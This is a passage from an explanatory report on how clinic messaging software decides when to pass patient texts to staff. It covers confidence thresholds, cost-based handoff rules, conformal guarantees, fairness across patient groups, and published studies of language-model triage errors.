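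None of these errors came with a sign of doubt, partly because of how the researchers defined an error. When a reply leaned towards yes or no, they counted a misreading as an error only if the model hadn't marked the reply as uncertain. They didn't collect token probabilities or repeated answers, so it is unclear whether another kind of score would have caught the mistakes. They list confidence estimation as a possible improvement.

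Some of the errors were also harmless or debatable. When a simulated patient answered a two-part question with "Absolutely", the model classified the question as unanswered, so the chatbot would have asked again. Of the errors on supposedly off-topic replies, 97% involved replies that began by addressing the question, such as "Medication? Goodness, no!" The model reasonably classified that reply as a no.

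GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and newer models may make fewer of these mistakes. A clinic can easily repeat the test using only its own questions and some replies whose meaning staff have agreed on.

### Training a model to wait

In *DoC*, Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh (November 2026) tested two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Sol, with extended reasoning turned off. They prompted the models to follow a medical conversation and either name a diagnosis or defer, then compared them with much smaller models they had trained to make the same choice.

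Training a model to wait requires examples of when to wait, but medical conversations usually come with only a final diagnosis. The researchers therefore had a model diagnose each training conversation several times at successive points. They found the point after which it was consistently right, then trained their system, DoC, to defer until that point and give the diagnosis from then on. Further training rewarded DoC for being early, correct and consistent, and penalized it more for a wrong first diagnosis than for never giving one. Those priorities also make sense for a clinic that can pass messages to staff.

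DoC's first diagnosis was right in 76.7% of 60 transcribed emergency simulations and 51.2% of 69 conversations from medical history-taking exams. It did best among the trained systems, which included ASPIRE, which has a separate component that predicts whether a diagnosis is correct, and classifiers that committed to a diagnosis once their confidence passed 0.5. With only 60 simulations, DoC's true accuracy on that test could be anywhere from about 65% to 86%.

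The researchers also counted how often each system failed to give the correct diagnosis from its first commitment onwards. DoC failed 16.4% of the time in the emergency simulations and 48.3% in the exam conversations, less often than any other system, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Sol. DoC had the advantage of training on similar conversations, including 4,411 synthetic ones for the emergency test. This suggests that a clinic with enough labelled examples could do better by training a small model than by letting a large one defer. But DoC still failed in almost half of the exam conversations, which is far too often for software to act alone.

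Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Sol are the newest models in these studies, and developers have since released stronger ones. None of the studies tested a language model's confidence on real text messages from patients.

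## Why a message the software understands can still need a person

Most of the scores described so far estimate how well the software has read a message, not how serious the message is. If a patient answers a reminder with "Yes I'll be there, chest is tight again", the software can be almost certain, correctly, that the patient is confirming, but a nurse would still want to see the text.

| | Nothing urgent | Something urgent |
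|---|---|---|
| Meaning is clear | "Yes, see you Tuesday" | "Yes I'll be there, chest is tight again" |
| Meaning is unclear | "ok but which one" | "worse than b4, took the other ones aswell" |

A confidence threshold sorts messages only by row, that is, by the software's confidence. It hands off "ok but which one", which a clerk could answer tomorrow, and lets the software handle the message about a tight chest without staff. It also hands off the message in the bottom right-hand cell, but only because that patient wrote vaguely.

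A message's tone is a poor guide to its urgency. In *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*, Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can tell which of two patient messages is more urgent. In their instructions, they warned the models that patients sometimes sound more alarmed than their condition warrants. Patients can also sound less alarmed than they should, like the one who mentions a tight chest as an afterthought.

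Doctors can judge what a message is about separately from whether it is urgent. In *Cloud vs. On-Premise Large Language Models for Urgent Patient-Portal Message Screening*, Moura Junior, Gallani and colleagues asked five epilepsy specialists to label 503 portal messages by type, such as a prescription question or a referral request, and by whether they were urgent. All five agreed about urgency for 76% of the messages and about type for 66%. The doctors chose between two levels of urgency but four types, so the higher agreement about urgency doesn't show that it is easier to judge.

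### Why a high score doesn't justify acting alone

Suppose the software reads 1,000 replies as confirmations, each with a score of 0.98, and 980 of the patients did mean to confirm. The scores are perfectly calibrated. But ten of those 980 patients also mentioned a worrying symptom. Recalibration won't find these ten, because the software read their intent correctly and their scores are accurate. A higher threshold won't separate them either, because all 1,000 replies have the same score.

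Acting alone is safe only if the reading is right and nothing else about the message needs a person:

P(safe to act) = P(reading is right) × P(nothing needs staff | reading is right)

The intent score estimates only the first factor. In this example the result is 0.98 × 970/980, or 0.97. If the patients were recovering from heart surgery and 100 of the 980 mentioned a symptom, the result would fall to 0.88 with the same intent scores. Since the second factor can't be more than 1, the software can hand off a message based on a low intent score alone, but it shouldn't act on a message just because the score is high.

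One reason the second factor may be low is that the list of intents leaves out the danger. A system whose only intents are confirm, cancel and rebook has no category for a tight chest, and "Yes I'll be there" is strong evidence for confirm even if the patient goes on to mention that symptom.

A message may also raise two issues, and software that acts only on the highest-scoring intent ignores the other. This does little harm when a patient confirms an appointment and asks about parking. But "Cancel Tuesday, they've kept me in hospital" is a clear cancellation from someone who may now need the appointment even more, and some hospitals respond to a cancellation by sending the patient back to their GP.

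The right response can also depend on the patient's record. "I've run out of my tablets" is easy to understand, but it is much more urgent if the tablets prevent seizures than if they are vitamin D. Gatto and colleagues had nurses and doctors compare invented messages, each attached to a real patient's anonymised record. When two messages seemed about equally urgent, the record often helped them decide which patient was at higher risk.

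Patients' records helped the models less. A medical model trained for the task chose the more urgent message 73% of the time with the record and 70% without it. Two other trained models barely changed, and an untrained one fell from 62% to 59%. The test used only 30 messages, paired in every possible way, so differences this small may be due to chance. Still, a clinic can't assume that connecting its software to patients' records will solve the problem.

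Sometimes the missing fact is in neither the message nor the patient's record. *Using large language model to guide patients* gives the example of a patient who asks for a COVID-19 antiviral but doesn't mention when the symptoms began, which the doctor needs to know before prescribing it. The software could identify the request with full confidence and still be unable to act on it.

### Would a longer list of intents help?

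Adding "reports a symptom" to the clinic's list of intents would help if the software can give one message several intents. It could then recognise the tight chest as well as the confirmation. If it has to choose one, it may still choose "confirm".

The intent "reports a symptom" covers both a runny nose and a stroke, so the clinic must either hand off every symptom or divide the category into urgent and non-urgent. Dividing it means the software has to judge seriousness as part of classifying intent, which is harder than recognising a confirmation.

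*Graph-Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Postoperative Patient Question Answering* describes a chatbot that used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer questions about recovery from plastic surgery. It checked each question for signs of an emergency before answering. The most accurate version handled 96.8% of 250 test questions correctly, but only 15 of the 20 emergency questions. The five emergency questions it got wrong included one about a swollen, hot and painful leg, which can mean a blood clot, and one about a sudden loss of feeling in an arm.

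Twenty questions are too few to give a precise error rate, and the researchers wrote the questions themselves. But both warning signs are well known, so a missing category in the list doesn't explain the chatbot's failure.

### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

In January 2026, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested only how ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health chatbot for the public, judged urgency (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). The chatbot then ran on a version of the small model GPT-5 mini. The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood results. They presented each of these 60 vignettes in 16 conditions, varying the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble getting to care, and whether the patient repeated someone else's opinion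 of the symptoms.

In each of the 960 responses, the chatbot had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department now. Three doctors had already decided which answers were right.

The chatbot under-triaged emergencies, judging them less urgent than they were, in 33 of 64 responses (52%). Those 64 responses covered only four vignettes about two conditions. Of the 33 errors, 28 involved asthma attacks and the other five involved diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In a separate test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, the chatbot missed none in 128 responses.

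The chatbot's explanations are more relevant here than the 52% figure. In one asthma case, it picked out the important fact, describing the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing. But it argued that the findings didn't prove respiratory failure and recommended waiting.

In borderline cases, the recommendation changed in 13.3% of responses when the patient added someone else's opinion, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", compared with 3.3% without such a remark. Some of the remarks were false alarms rather than reassurance, and only slightly more than half of the changes were towards less urgent care.

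The study made the chatbot pick a lettered answer and forbade it to ask questions, which isn't how people normally use one. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, May 2026) investigated whether this format caused some of the failures. The researchers gave the 60 vignettes to three small open-weight models, asking for either a multiple-choice or a free-text answer, and examined the models' internal calculations.

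While each model was processing a case, a simple classifier trained on its internal calculations could identify cases where emergency care was a correct answer, with an AUC of at least 0.95 in both the multiple-choice and free-text formats. Just before the model chose a letter, the AUC was 0.87, 0.84 and 0.53 for the three models. The calculations therefore contained information about urgency, but it was weaker when the model had to answer. The AUC was about as low before a free-text answer, so the multiple-choice format can't fully explain the drop.

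Free text raised the smallest model's accuracy from 55% to 72% but lowered a larger model's from 82% to 72%. Just changing which letter stood for which answer raised the smallest model's accuracy to 70%, so many of its apparent triage errors came from how the options were lettered.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested larger commercial models in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. In an early version of the paper, three of five models sent an asthma patient to the emergency department in all 25 free-text answers, but in no more than 6 of 25 when they had to choose a lettered option. The revised version added a test of six models on the original vignettes, where the effect was reversed.

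| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage of the four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the original instructions | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter only | 21% |

Every under-triaged answer to the rewritten cases in free text still advised seeing a doctor within a day or two. Many also told the patient to go to the emergency department if, for example, their blood sugar was high. Two language models then had to convert this advice into one of the four original options.

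The 52% therefore isn't a reliable error rate for language models in general. The asthma case without test results is a more consistent problem, because the six models sent that patient to the emergency department in at most a third of their answers, whatever the format. But a doctor who reviewed some of the answers disagreed that the patient had to go there. The models seem dependable on textbook emergencies but inconsistent when the urgency depends on how quickly a condition might worsen.

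A clinic would probably have passed nearly all of these cases to staff anyway, since the patient should see a doctor within 48 hours. The danger is that the message would wait in the ordinary queue.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues recorded their highest accuracy, 90%, when they instructed the model to consider how serious a condition might be separately from how soon the patient needed care. This is only weak evidence that the instructions helped. The researchers ran them once, and the same model got two fewer of the 60 vignettes right (87%) when it simply had to answer with a letter.

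### When the patient doesn't reply

Software can't score a message that a patient never sends. When a patient doesn't reply, UCLH's reminder system leaves the appointment in place, and a check-in programme may send its next text on schedule. Either way, the software can't tell whether the patient is well, busy or too ill to answer.

Patients who don't respond seem to fare somewhat worse. The review *Automated Discharge Instructions in Medical and Surgical Care* cites a 2016 study by Olsen and colleagues of 6,867 patients who got an automated phone call after leaving hospital. Of those who didn't respond, 8.4% were back in hospital within 30 days, compared with 5.0% of those who answered all five questions.

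A patient's silence may result from a readmission rather than warn of one. In *Predicting readmission of heart failure patients using automated follow-up calls*, 365 of 1,095 patients (33%) didn't answer the first call or its general question about how they were. The researchers suggest that some of the patients who stopped responding may already have been back in hospital, but they had no readmission dates to check this against.

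Ignoring silence could also affect some groups more than others. In the University of Pennsylvania trial, Profka and colleagues found that 59% of the "minimalists", who answered about a third of their check-ins, were Black, compared with 38% of the "enthusiasts", who answered nearly all of them. The analysis left out patients who never wrote.

But handing off every unanswered text would create a lot of work. In Olsen and colleagues' study, more than 90% of the patients who didn't respond stayed out of hospital. *Can Automated Text Messaging Successfully Monitor Antibiotic Adherence for Urban Adolescents* describes daily texts to young women with a pelvic infection. They answered 53% of the texts on average, with the rate falling from 62% in the first week to 47% in the second. Thirteen of the 91 patients never answered a text about their medicine, but only six patients missed their two-week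 follow-up visit, so at least seven of the 13 came back.

Flagging patients who usually answer and then stop may be more useful than flagging everyone who misses several texts in a row. If every patient missed 47% of texts at random, three in a row would go unanswered about 10% of the time. Real patients vary much more than that in how often they reply, and a rule based on consecutive missed texts would keep flagging those who never text.

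The software also needs to accept messages that don't answer a question. In the Pennsylvania pilot, patients made 41 of the 301 requests for help (13.6%) outside a scheduled check-in, according to Bressman and colleagues.

### When someone else is writing

Relatives often text on a patient's behalf, and software that identifies patients by phone number may then open the wrong record. If a daughter manages her father's appointments from her own phone, "I've got chest pain" could be about either of them. A relative may also play down a symptom that the patient would have described as severe.

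Gleason (2026), in *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI*, describes software at Johns Hopkins University that uses a language model to label the writer of a portal message as the patient, a care partner or ambiguous. The developers tried it on messages from the accounts of 497 older adults. It sometimes labeled the writer a care partner when the patient was writing and had only mentioned a spouse or other relative. Gleason gives no error rate because the project tested whether the software worked, not its accuracy.

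When a text mentions a symptom, a clinic could have staff ask who is ill. The software shouldn't delay the handoff to find out first.

### Rules that override confidence

An override rule sends a message to staff however confident the software is about its intent:

hand off if (intent score is below the threshold) or (the text contains a danger word) or (the topic is on the staff list)

If "chest" is on the list of danger words, the reply about the tight chest goes to a nurse even if it scores 0.98 as a confirmation. The software can still confirm the appointment. The plastic surgery study recommends a similar rule that would direct patients who report signs such as swelling in one limb to emergency services without involving the language model.

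A clinic might set topic rules that send staff every message about self-harm or a change of dose, and every symptom reported in the first three days after surgery. The rules could also use the patient's record, for example to hand off any mention of a temperature from a patient having chemotherapy. Topic rules can catch unusual wording that a list of words would miss, but only if the software recognises the topic.

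ChatGPT Health's crisis banner, which gives details of a suicide helpline, can fail to appear when it is needed. It appeared in all 16 responses to a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills, but in none when Ramaswamy and colleagues added normal blood results to the same case. Only four of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts triggered it. Blood results wouldn't affect a keyword rule for "pills", but the rule would miss a patient who wrote only about not wanting to wake up.

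Because the conditions are joined with "or", adding an override can't make the software miss more messages or raise fewer false alarms. In the first section's example, the software handed off 300 of 1,000 messages and missed 10 of the 80 that needed staff. Suppose a list of danger words flags 60 of the 700 messages the software kept, including four of the ten it missed. Sensitivity rises from 87.5% to 92.5%, but staff open 56 more messages that didn't need them, or 14 for each extra one that did.

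The real cost can be higher. Swaminathan and colleagues' random sample of messages containing crisis-related words had 34 false alarms for each real crisis.

A model that judges urgency separately from intent may be more selective. Moura Junior and colleagues tested six language models on the 384 epilepsy messages whose urgency all five doctors agreed on. Five of the models flagged all 13 urgent messages, but each also raised 22 to 54 false alarms, so 19% to 37% of their flags were correct. With only 13 urgent messages, the true sensitivity could be as low as 75%. The test also left out the 119 messages the doctors disagreed about, which are probably the hardest for software too.

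A clinic can count how often each danger word leads staff to a real problem and narrow the rules for words that rarely do, but it should be careful about deleting them. If a word has flagged 200 harmless messages and no dangerous ones, about 1.5% of the messages it flags in the long run could still be dangerous. That may justify the extra reading if the word is meant to catch strokes.

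## Setting the threshold: costs, workload and asking again

Whether a danger word is worth the extra reading depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. A clinic can use the same comparison to set the threshold on any calibrated score.

### Comparing a handoff with an error

Suppose the software reads a reply as a cancellation, and the chance that this is right is p. If the software cancels the appointment, the expected cost is (1 − p) × E, where E is the cost of an error. If it hands the reply off, the cost is h, which is mostly staff time. Handing off is cheaper when

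(1 − p) × E > h, or 1 − p > h/E

The software should therefore hand off when the chance of error exceeds the cost of a handoff divided by the cost of an error. This is Chow's rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970).

If a clinic counts a handoff as 1 and a mistaken cancellation as 20, the software should hand off when the chance of error is above 1/20, so the confidence threshold is 0.95. A mistaken confirmation usually does less harm. If the clinic counts it as 4, the threshold for confirmations is 0.75.

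The rule works only if p is a calibrated probability. If cancellations that score 0.95 are right only 90% of the time, acting on one has an expected cost of 2, twice the cost of a handoff. The scores need to be accurate mainly near the threshold, though. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that with a threshold of 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each category.

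A setting labelled "confidence" may not involve a probability. RiTA, a texting assistant from the property data company CoreLogic, lets users choose between standard and high confidence. On the standard setting, the default, RiTA replies to most messages even if it can't fully interpret them. On the high setting, it leaves a message to a person if the message is longer than 250 characters or matches conflicting phrases, such as "yes" and "no". These rules are sensible, but they don't account for how much harm an error could do. The text "Yes I'll be there, chest is tight again" would pass the length check at 39 characters.

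### A lower threshold for hazards

For hazard messages, p is the chance that a message reports something dangerous. If the software doesn't flag the message, the expected cost is p × C, where C is the cost of a miss. If it does, the expected cost is (1 − p) × c, where c is the cost of a false alarm. The software should flag the message when

p × C > (1 − p) × c, or p > c/(C + c)

If a miss is 25 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/26, or 0.038. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.01. Developers have used both figures in systems described in the next section. In the 25-to-1 case, Chow's rule would give 1/25 instead of 1/26, because it penalizes every handoff, while the hazard rule penalizes only false alarms.

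At a threshold of 0.038, a message that barely meets it has about a 1 in 26 chance of being dangerous, so staff open about 25 harmless messages like it for each dangerous one. Messages with higher scores are less likely to be false alarms.

Miscalibration can greatly increase staff workload at these low thresholds. Suppose the clinic in the earlier example, where 0.5% of messages were crises, used a model trained on data in which 32% were. If it set the threshold at 0.038 without correcting the model's scores, staff would open about 2,300 harmless messages for each crisis among the messages scoring just above the threshold.

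Low thresholds are also hard to check. If five of 500 messages scored around 0.01 are hazards, the true rate could be from about 0.3% to 2.3%. If it is near 2.3%, the clinic should be flagging messages with even lower scores.

A clinic can compare the effects of different cost ratios, though no formula can supply the right one. Qiang and colleagues trained their emergency triage software with several penalties for under-triage relative to over-triage (judging a case more urgent than it is). The table shows the results on records from a dataset of 418,100 emergency visits.

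| Penalty ratio | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 12.6% |
| 2 | 10.8% | 14.1% |
| 3 | 9.6% | 15.1% |
| 5 | 8.0% | 18.5% |

They preferred a ratio of 3, but moving from 3 to 5 adds only about two over-triaged patients for each under-triaged patient it avoids. A hospital that considers under-triage three times as bad as over-triage might therefore do better with the software trained at 5, although this count ignores how many urgency levels each error was off by.

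Developers can also express the preference in words. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) instructs a language model to choose the higher-risk label if it is unsure between two neighbouring urgency levels, and to escalate more readily for groups such as infants and pregnant patients. This is easy to set up, but a clinic would have to count the model's errors to find out the cost ratio applied in practice.

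### When staff can read only 200 messages

The cost rules assume that staff can read everything the software flags. If they can't, their capacity sets the threshold.

A clinic can compare thresholds by drawing a risk–coverage curve. It sorts past messages by score and, for each possible threshold, plots coverage against risk. Coverage is the share of messages the software would keep, and risk is the share of those kept messages that needed staff.

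Suppose 80 of 1,000 messages need staff, as in the first section, and the software gives each message a calibrated probability of needing them. The 100 highest-scoring messages average 0.40, the next 100 average 0.20, the next 150 average 0.08, the next 250 average 0.02, and the last 400 average 0.0075. If staff read from the top, these are the points on the curve:

| Messages staff read | Coverage | Messages missed | Risk among kept messages | Sensitivity |
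|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80 | 8.0% | 0% |
| 100 | 90% | 40 | 4.4% | 50% |
| 200 | 80% | 20 | 2.5% | 75% |
| 350 | 65% | 8 | 1.2% | 90% |
| 600 | 40% | 3 | 0.75% | 96% |

If staff can read only 200 messages, they miss 20 that needed them. If the clinic believes a miss is 25 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would be 0.038, and staff would read roughly the top 350 messages and miss eight. Stopping at 200 leaves unread a group of messages with 138 false alarms and 12 that need staff, which is justified only if a miss is at most about 12 times as bad as a false alarm.

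The clinic can use this to argue for more staff time. Reading another 150 messages would catch 12 more that needed staff, while the next 250 would add only five. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes the same diminishing returns in Chow's work, where the slope of the curve relating errors to rejections equals the threshold.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) distinguishes two ways to set a threshold without assigning a penalty to each handoff. The first maximizes coverage while keeping risk below a limit. In the example, staff would read about 350 messages if the limit were 1.5%. The second minimizes risk at a required coverage, which suits a clinic whose staff can read only 200 messages.

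When capacity sets the threshold, the software has to put the messages in the right order but doesn't need calibrated scores. A ranking based on comparing messages in pairs, such as the one Gatto and colleagues tested, could be enough. But if staff stop after 200 messages, the clinic can't determine from the ranking alone whether message 201 is dangerous. Staff will miss more ill patients on days when unusually many are ill, so the clinic also needs a probability above which someone reads the message even if that means overtime.

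A better score can reduce errors without adding work. Qiang and colleagues compared several scores for choosing which 80% of emergency cases the software should decide. Choosing the cases with the highest predicted probability gave an average triage penalty of 0.315. Using their own score, which also depends on how complete and consistent the patient's information is, lowered the penalty to 0.208 with the same predictions.

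The errors that remain after uncertain cases are handed off may still be dangerous. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* (2026), software that classified images of the gut was right 68% of the time on all cases and 85% on the quarter it was most confident about. Most of the improvement came from recognising normal images, and even in that quarter the software detected only 61% of abnormal ones. A clinic should therefore plot missed hazards separately from other errors.

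### Asking the patient

The software can also ask the patient what they meant. Using two thresholds to decide when to ask goes back to Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), which discusses a scheduling assistant called LookOut. In a 2026 university lecture, Mutlu summarises the three options as act, ask and wait. For a clinic, the third option would be a handoff to staff.

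Suppose the software asks "Do you want to cancel Tuesday's appointment?" If the patient says yes, it cancels. If the patient says no, it passes the message to staff. If a question costs a, including the delay and annoyance, the expected cost of asking is a + (1 − p) × h. Comparing this with the cost of the other two actions gives two thresholds:

hand off if p < a/h

act if p > 1 − a/(E − h)

With the earlier costs of 1 for a handoff and 20 for a mistaken cancellation, and a cost of 0.4 for a question, the software should hand off when its confidence is below 0.40, act above 0.98 and ask in between. Without the question, it would act above 0.95 and hand off everything else. The question therefore replaces many handoffs and some actions the software would have taken without checking. If a question cost 0.95 or more, it would never be worth asking.

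This assumes that every patient answers. If only a share r answer, and staff get the other patients' messages, the lower threshold rises to a/(r × h). The "enthusiasts" in the University of Pennsylvania trial answered 91.6% of their check-ins, which would put the lower threshold at 0.44. The "nonadapters" answered 39.1%, which would put it above 1, so the software should never ask them. Patients may answer a clarifying question more often than a routine check-in, but no published study seems to have measured this for texts from a clinic.

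Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, explains why further evidence is sometimes useless. The paper is about AI agents that can pass a task to a stronger model, but the mathematics also applies here. If a score is calibrated, new evidence doesn't change it on average. A score of 0.70 might rise to 0.99 if the patient says yes and fall to almost 0 if the patient says no, but those outcomes, weighted by their likelihood, still average 0.70. Asking the patient helps because either answer moves the score across a threshold. There is no reason to ask if no likely answer would change what the software does.

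Asking also doesn't help if the possible answers don't include what the patient wants, or if the patient has already answered and the software still can't interpret the reply. One question is probably enough before a handoff. Chen and colleagues' software for Nashville's non-emergency phone line allowed three, but a caller is still on the line, while someone who texts may have put their phone away.

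If a message might report a hazard, the software should hand it to staff immediately, because it is unsafe to wait for the patient to clarify. A patient who texts "worse than b4, took the other ones aswell" may soon be too ill to reply. The software can also ask right away which tablets the patient took, so the answer may be there when the nurse opens the message.

### Allowing for mistakes by staff

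Chow's rule assumes that a handoff always leads to the right result, but staff misread messages too. Shaikh extends the rule to a fallible helper who is right with probability q:

hand off if p < q − h/E

Suppose the software has a 0.85 chance of being right about each of two messages, and h/E is 0.05. The first refers to "the one after my bloods", which a clerk with the diary open would understand 99% of the time. The threshold is 0.94, so the software should hand the message off. The second contains drug abbreviations that the clerk would get right only 80% of the time. The threshold is 0.75, so the software shouldn't hand the message to that clerk. The clinic could instead send it to a pharmacist, who has a higher q.

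Learning to defer uses a second model, called a rejector, to make this comparison for each message. The rejector learns from past cases which kinds of message the software gets right and which kinds staff get right. The clinic therefore needs records of how staff interpreted messages and what the patients meant, including messages the software would normally handle alone, and few clinics are likely to have such records.

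Fang and Nalisnick (2026) point out in *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction* that a poor rejector, the part of the system that decides whether to defer, can undermine the whole system. Their method flags cases where that decision is uncertain. They found that this led to safer decisions in tests such as classifying images and hate speech. A clinic could send all such uncertain cases to staff.

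Islam and colleagues improved accuracy by dividing cases between two models, although this means their software defers to another model instead of a person. A language model used written descriptions of lung nodules to judge whether they were cancerous. It passed a case to an image-trained model when its calibrated probability of cancer was between 0.22 and 0.78. The language model decided 76.5% of the 955 cases. The combination was right 86.9% of the time, compared with 83.0% for the best language model alone and 85.1% for the image model alone. The handoff used a simple confidence threshold, so a clinic may not need a rejector to benefit from a second opinion.

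### Statistical guarantees

A threshold that did well on past messages may do worse on new ones, partly because the past messages happened to suit it. Selective classification, in which software decides some cases and abstains on the rest, can come with a statistical guarantee that accounts for this element of chance. The clinic counts the errors among the past messages that the software would have kept, then calculates the highest error rate that could plausibly have produced that count. It uses the threshold only if that rate is no higher than the error rate it is willing to accept.

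For example, if the software keeps 299 messages and none of them needed staff, the clinic can be 95% confident that the true miss rate among kept messages is below 1%, provided it chose the threshold in advance. If the clinic tries ten thresholds, one may pass by luck, so it needs stronger evidence for each. The usual Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% chance of a false guarantee by ten, and the clinic then needs 528 kept messages without a miss.

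Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, applied this method to heart-rhythm alarms in intensive care, 71% of which were false. Their software keeps an alarm, suppresses it or defers it for review. The method guarantees, with 95% confidence, that no more than 5% of suppressed alarms are genuine. In the main test, the software suppressed 74.8% of false alarms and 1.5% of genuine ones.

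Trying more policies made the guarantee harder to obtain. When the researchers chose a policy on one set of alarms and checked it on another, a search over 885 policies met the 5% limit in one of 15 runs, while a simpler search over 59 policies met it in six. A 2% limit was almost never achievable with roughly 1,600 labelled alarms per run.

A clinic also needs to know what the limit is a percentage of. With a 10% limit, the software stayed within the limit on average, since about 7% of the alarms it suppressed were genuine. But it suppressed so many alarms that they included 690 of the 4,323 genuine ones (16%). With the 5% limit, it suppressed 105 genuine alarms (2.4%).

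The guarantee assumes that the alarms are independent. Syed and Yasaei acknowledge that alarms from the same patient record aren't, but a further check for this changed none of their results. Text messages have the same problem, because one patient may send ten similar messages that the software misreads in the same way.

Conformal prediction gives a different guarantee. The software scores each labelled past message as 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct label. With 99 messages and a target of 90%, it uses the 90th smallest score as a cut-off. For a new message, it scores each possible label the same way and keeps those with scores no higher than the cut-off.

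Suppose the cut-off is 0.35, and the software keeps a label only if 1 minus its probability is below the cut-off. If a message has a 0.90 chance of not needing staff, the software keeps that label, which scores 0.10, and drops the other, which scores 0.90. With only that label left, the software can handle the message. If the chances are 0.60 and 0.40, the scores are 0.40 and 0.60, so the software keeps neither label and the message goes to staff. With a higher cut-off, some messages would keep both labels, and those would go to staff too.

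The guarantee is that the kept labels include the right one for at least 90% of messages. That can still leave patients who need staff unprotected. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, show that if the target allows a share α of errors and a share π of cases are dangerous, the guarantee for dangerous cases is only

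max(0, 1 − α/π)

If 8% of messages need staff, the software could miss all of them and still meet a 90% accuracy target, because it would be right about the other 92%.

Li and colleagues found a less extreme version in records of 123 lung cancer patients, 28 of whom died within two years. A correction for the death rate reduced the share of patients sent for human review from 100% to 42.5%, while the overall share of correct label sets barely changed, from 91.7% to 91.0%. The correction looks successful by those two measures, but with it the software cleared 39% of the patients who went on to die.

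Calibrating each category separately fixes this if there are enough examples. In the same study, the software cleared a smaller share of dying patients (1.7%) with separate cut-offs, but it sent 95.6% of all patients for review. The method needs at least nine dangerous cases before it can clear anyone at a 90% target. At 99% it needs at least 99, and finding them would take a lot of labelling if hazards are rare.

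Conformal prediction also assumes exchangeability, which roughly means that new messages come from the same mix as the labelled ones. A new clinic, a reworded reminder or a flu outbreak can break this assumption. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the software met its 90% target on images like the training data but reached only 84% on another dataset. The share of cases it accepted fell from 32% to 11.5%, so many more would have gone to specialists. In *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* (2026), a study of pancreatic cancer, four conformal methods were tested on a new group of patients with a 95% target, and none exceeded about 85%.

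### Groups that benefit less from abstention

Handing off uncertain messages usually makes the software more accurate on the rest, but some groups of patients may benefit much less than others. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested this on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. Average accuracy rose on all five as the models abstained more, but the accuracy gaps between groups tended to widen.

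In one dataset, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and models often learn to rely on negation words as a shortcut. When the model abstained on half of the cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, abstaining lowered accuracy for the worst group, because the model was wrong more often on that group's photographs when it was more confident. A higher threshold would make that problem worse.

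A similar shortcut could cause errors with patients' texts. If software has learned that "no" usually means a cancellation, it may misread, with high confidence, patients who tend to write "no problem" or "no worries". The software would handle those replies itself and pass staff others that it had interpreted correctly but with lower confidence.

Jones and colleagues found that abstention helped every group when they first trained the models to be about equally accurate across groups. That training requires a group label for each example, which a clinic may not have or may not want to record.

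Later papers differ on how much abstention is to blame for unfairness between groups. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that passing uncertain cases to people is "far from a neutral fix", because uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) agrees that confidence-based abstention affects small groups more, but cites a 2021 result by Schreuder and Chzhen that software can't always meet certain standards of fairness if it must decide every case. The 2026 paper's method uses evidence from broader groups when a small group has little data, and abstains only if the evidence rules out every consistent prediction.

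The pattern also depends on which groups a study compares. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested software that predicts pupils' answers and abstained about 20% of the time overall. The rate was 19–22% for every gender group, but rose from 15–18% for younger pupils to 22–29% for older ones. The researchers didn't consider this unfair, since they saw no sign that the software deferred any group's cases more often than their difficulty justified.

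A clinic can set a separate threshold for each group, but it usually can't equalise both error rates and handoff rates. If the software reads Spanish less accurately than English, the clinic has to hand off more Spanish messages to make the error rates equal. With equal handoff rates, more errors would remain in the Spanish messages. Handing off more is probably the better choice if someone who reads Spanish can answer promptly. If those messages would wait three days for an interpreter, Spanish-speaking patients would still be at a disadvantage because of the delay.

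## How well software picks out the messages that need staff

Even a well-chosen threshold won't help if the software gives dangerous messages the wrong scores. To check this, researchers run software on real patient messages and compare its choices with those of health professionals. They have done this with replies to heart-health texts, chat messages to an online mental health company, texts from low-income Americans, and portal messages to an epilepsy clinic.

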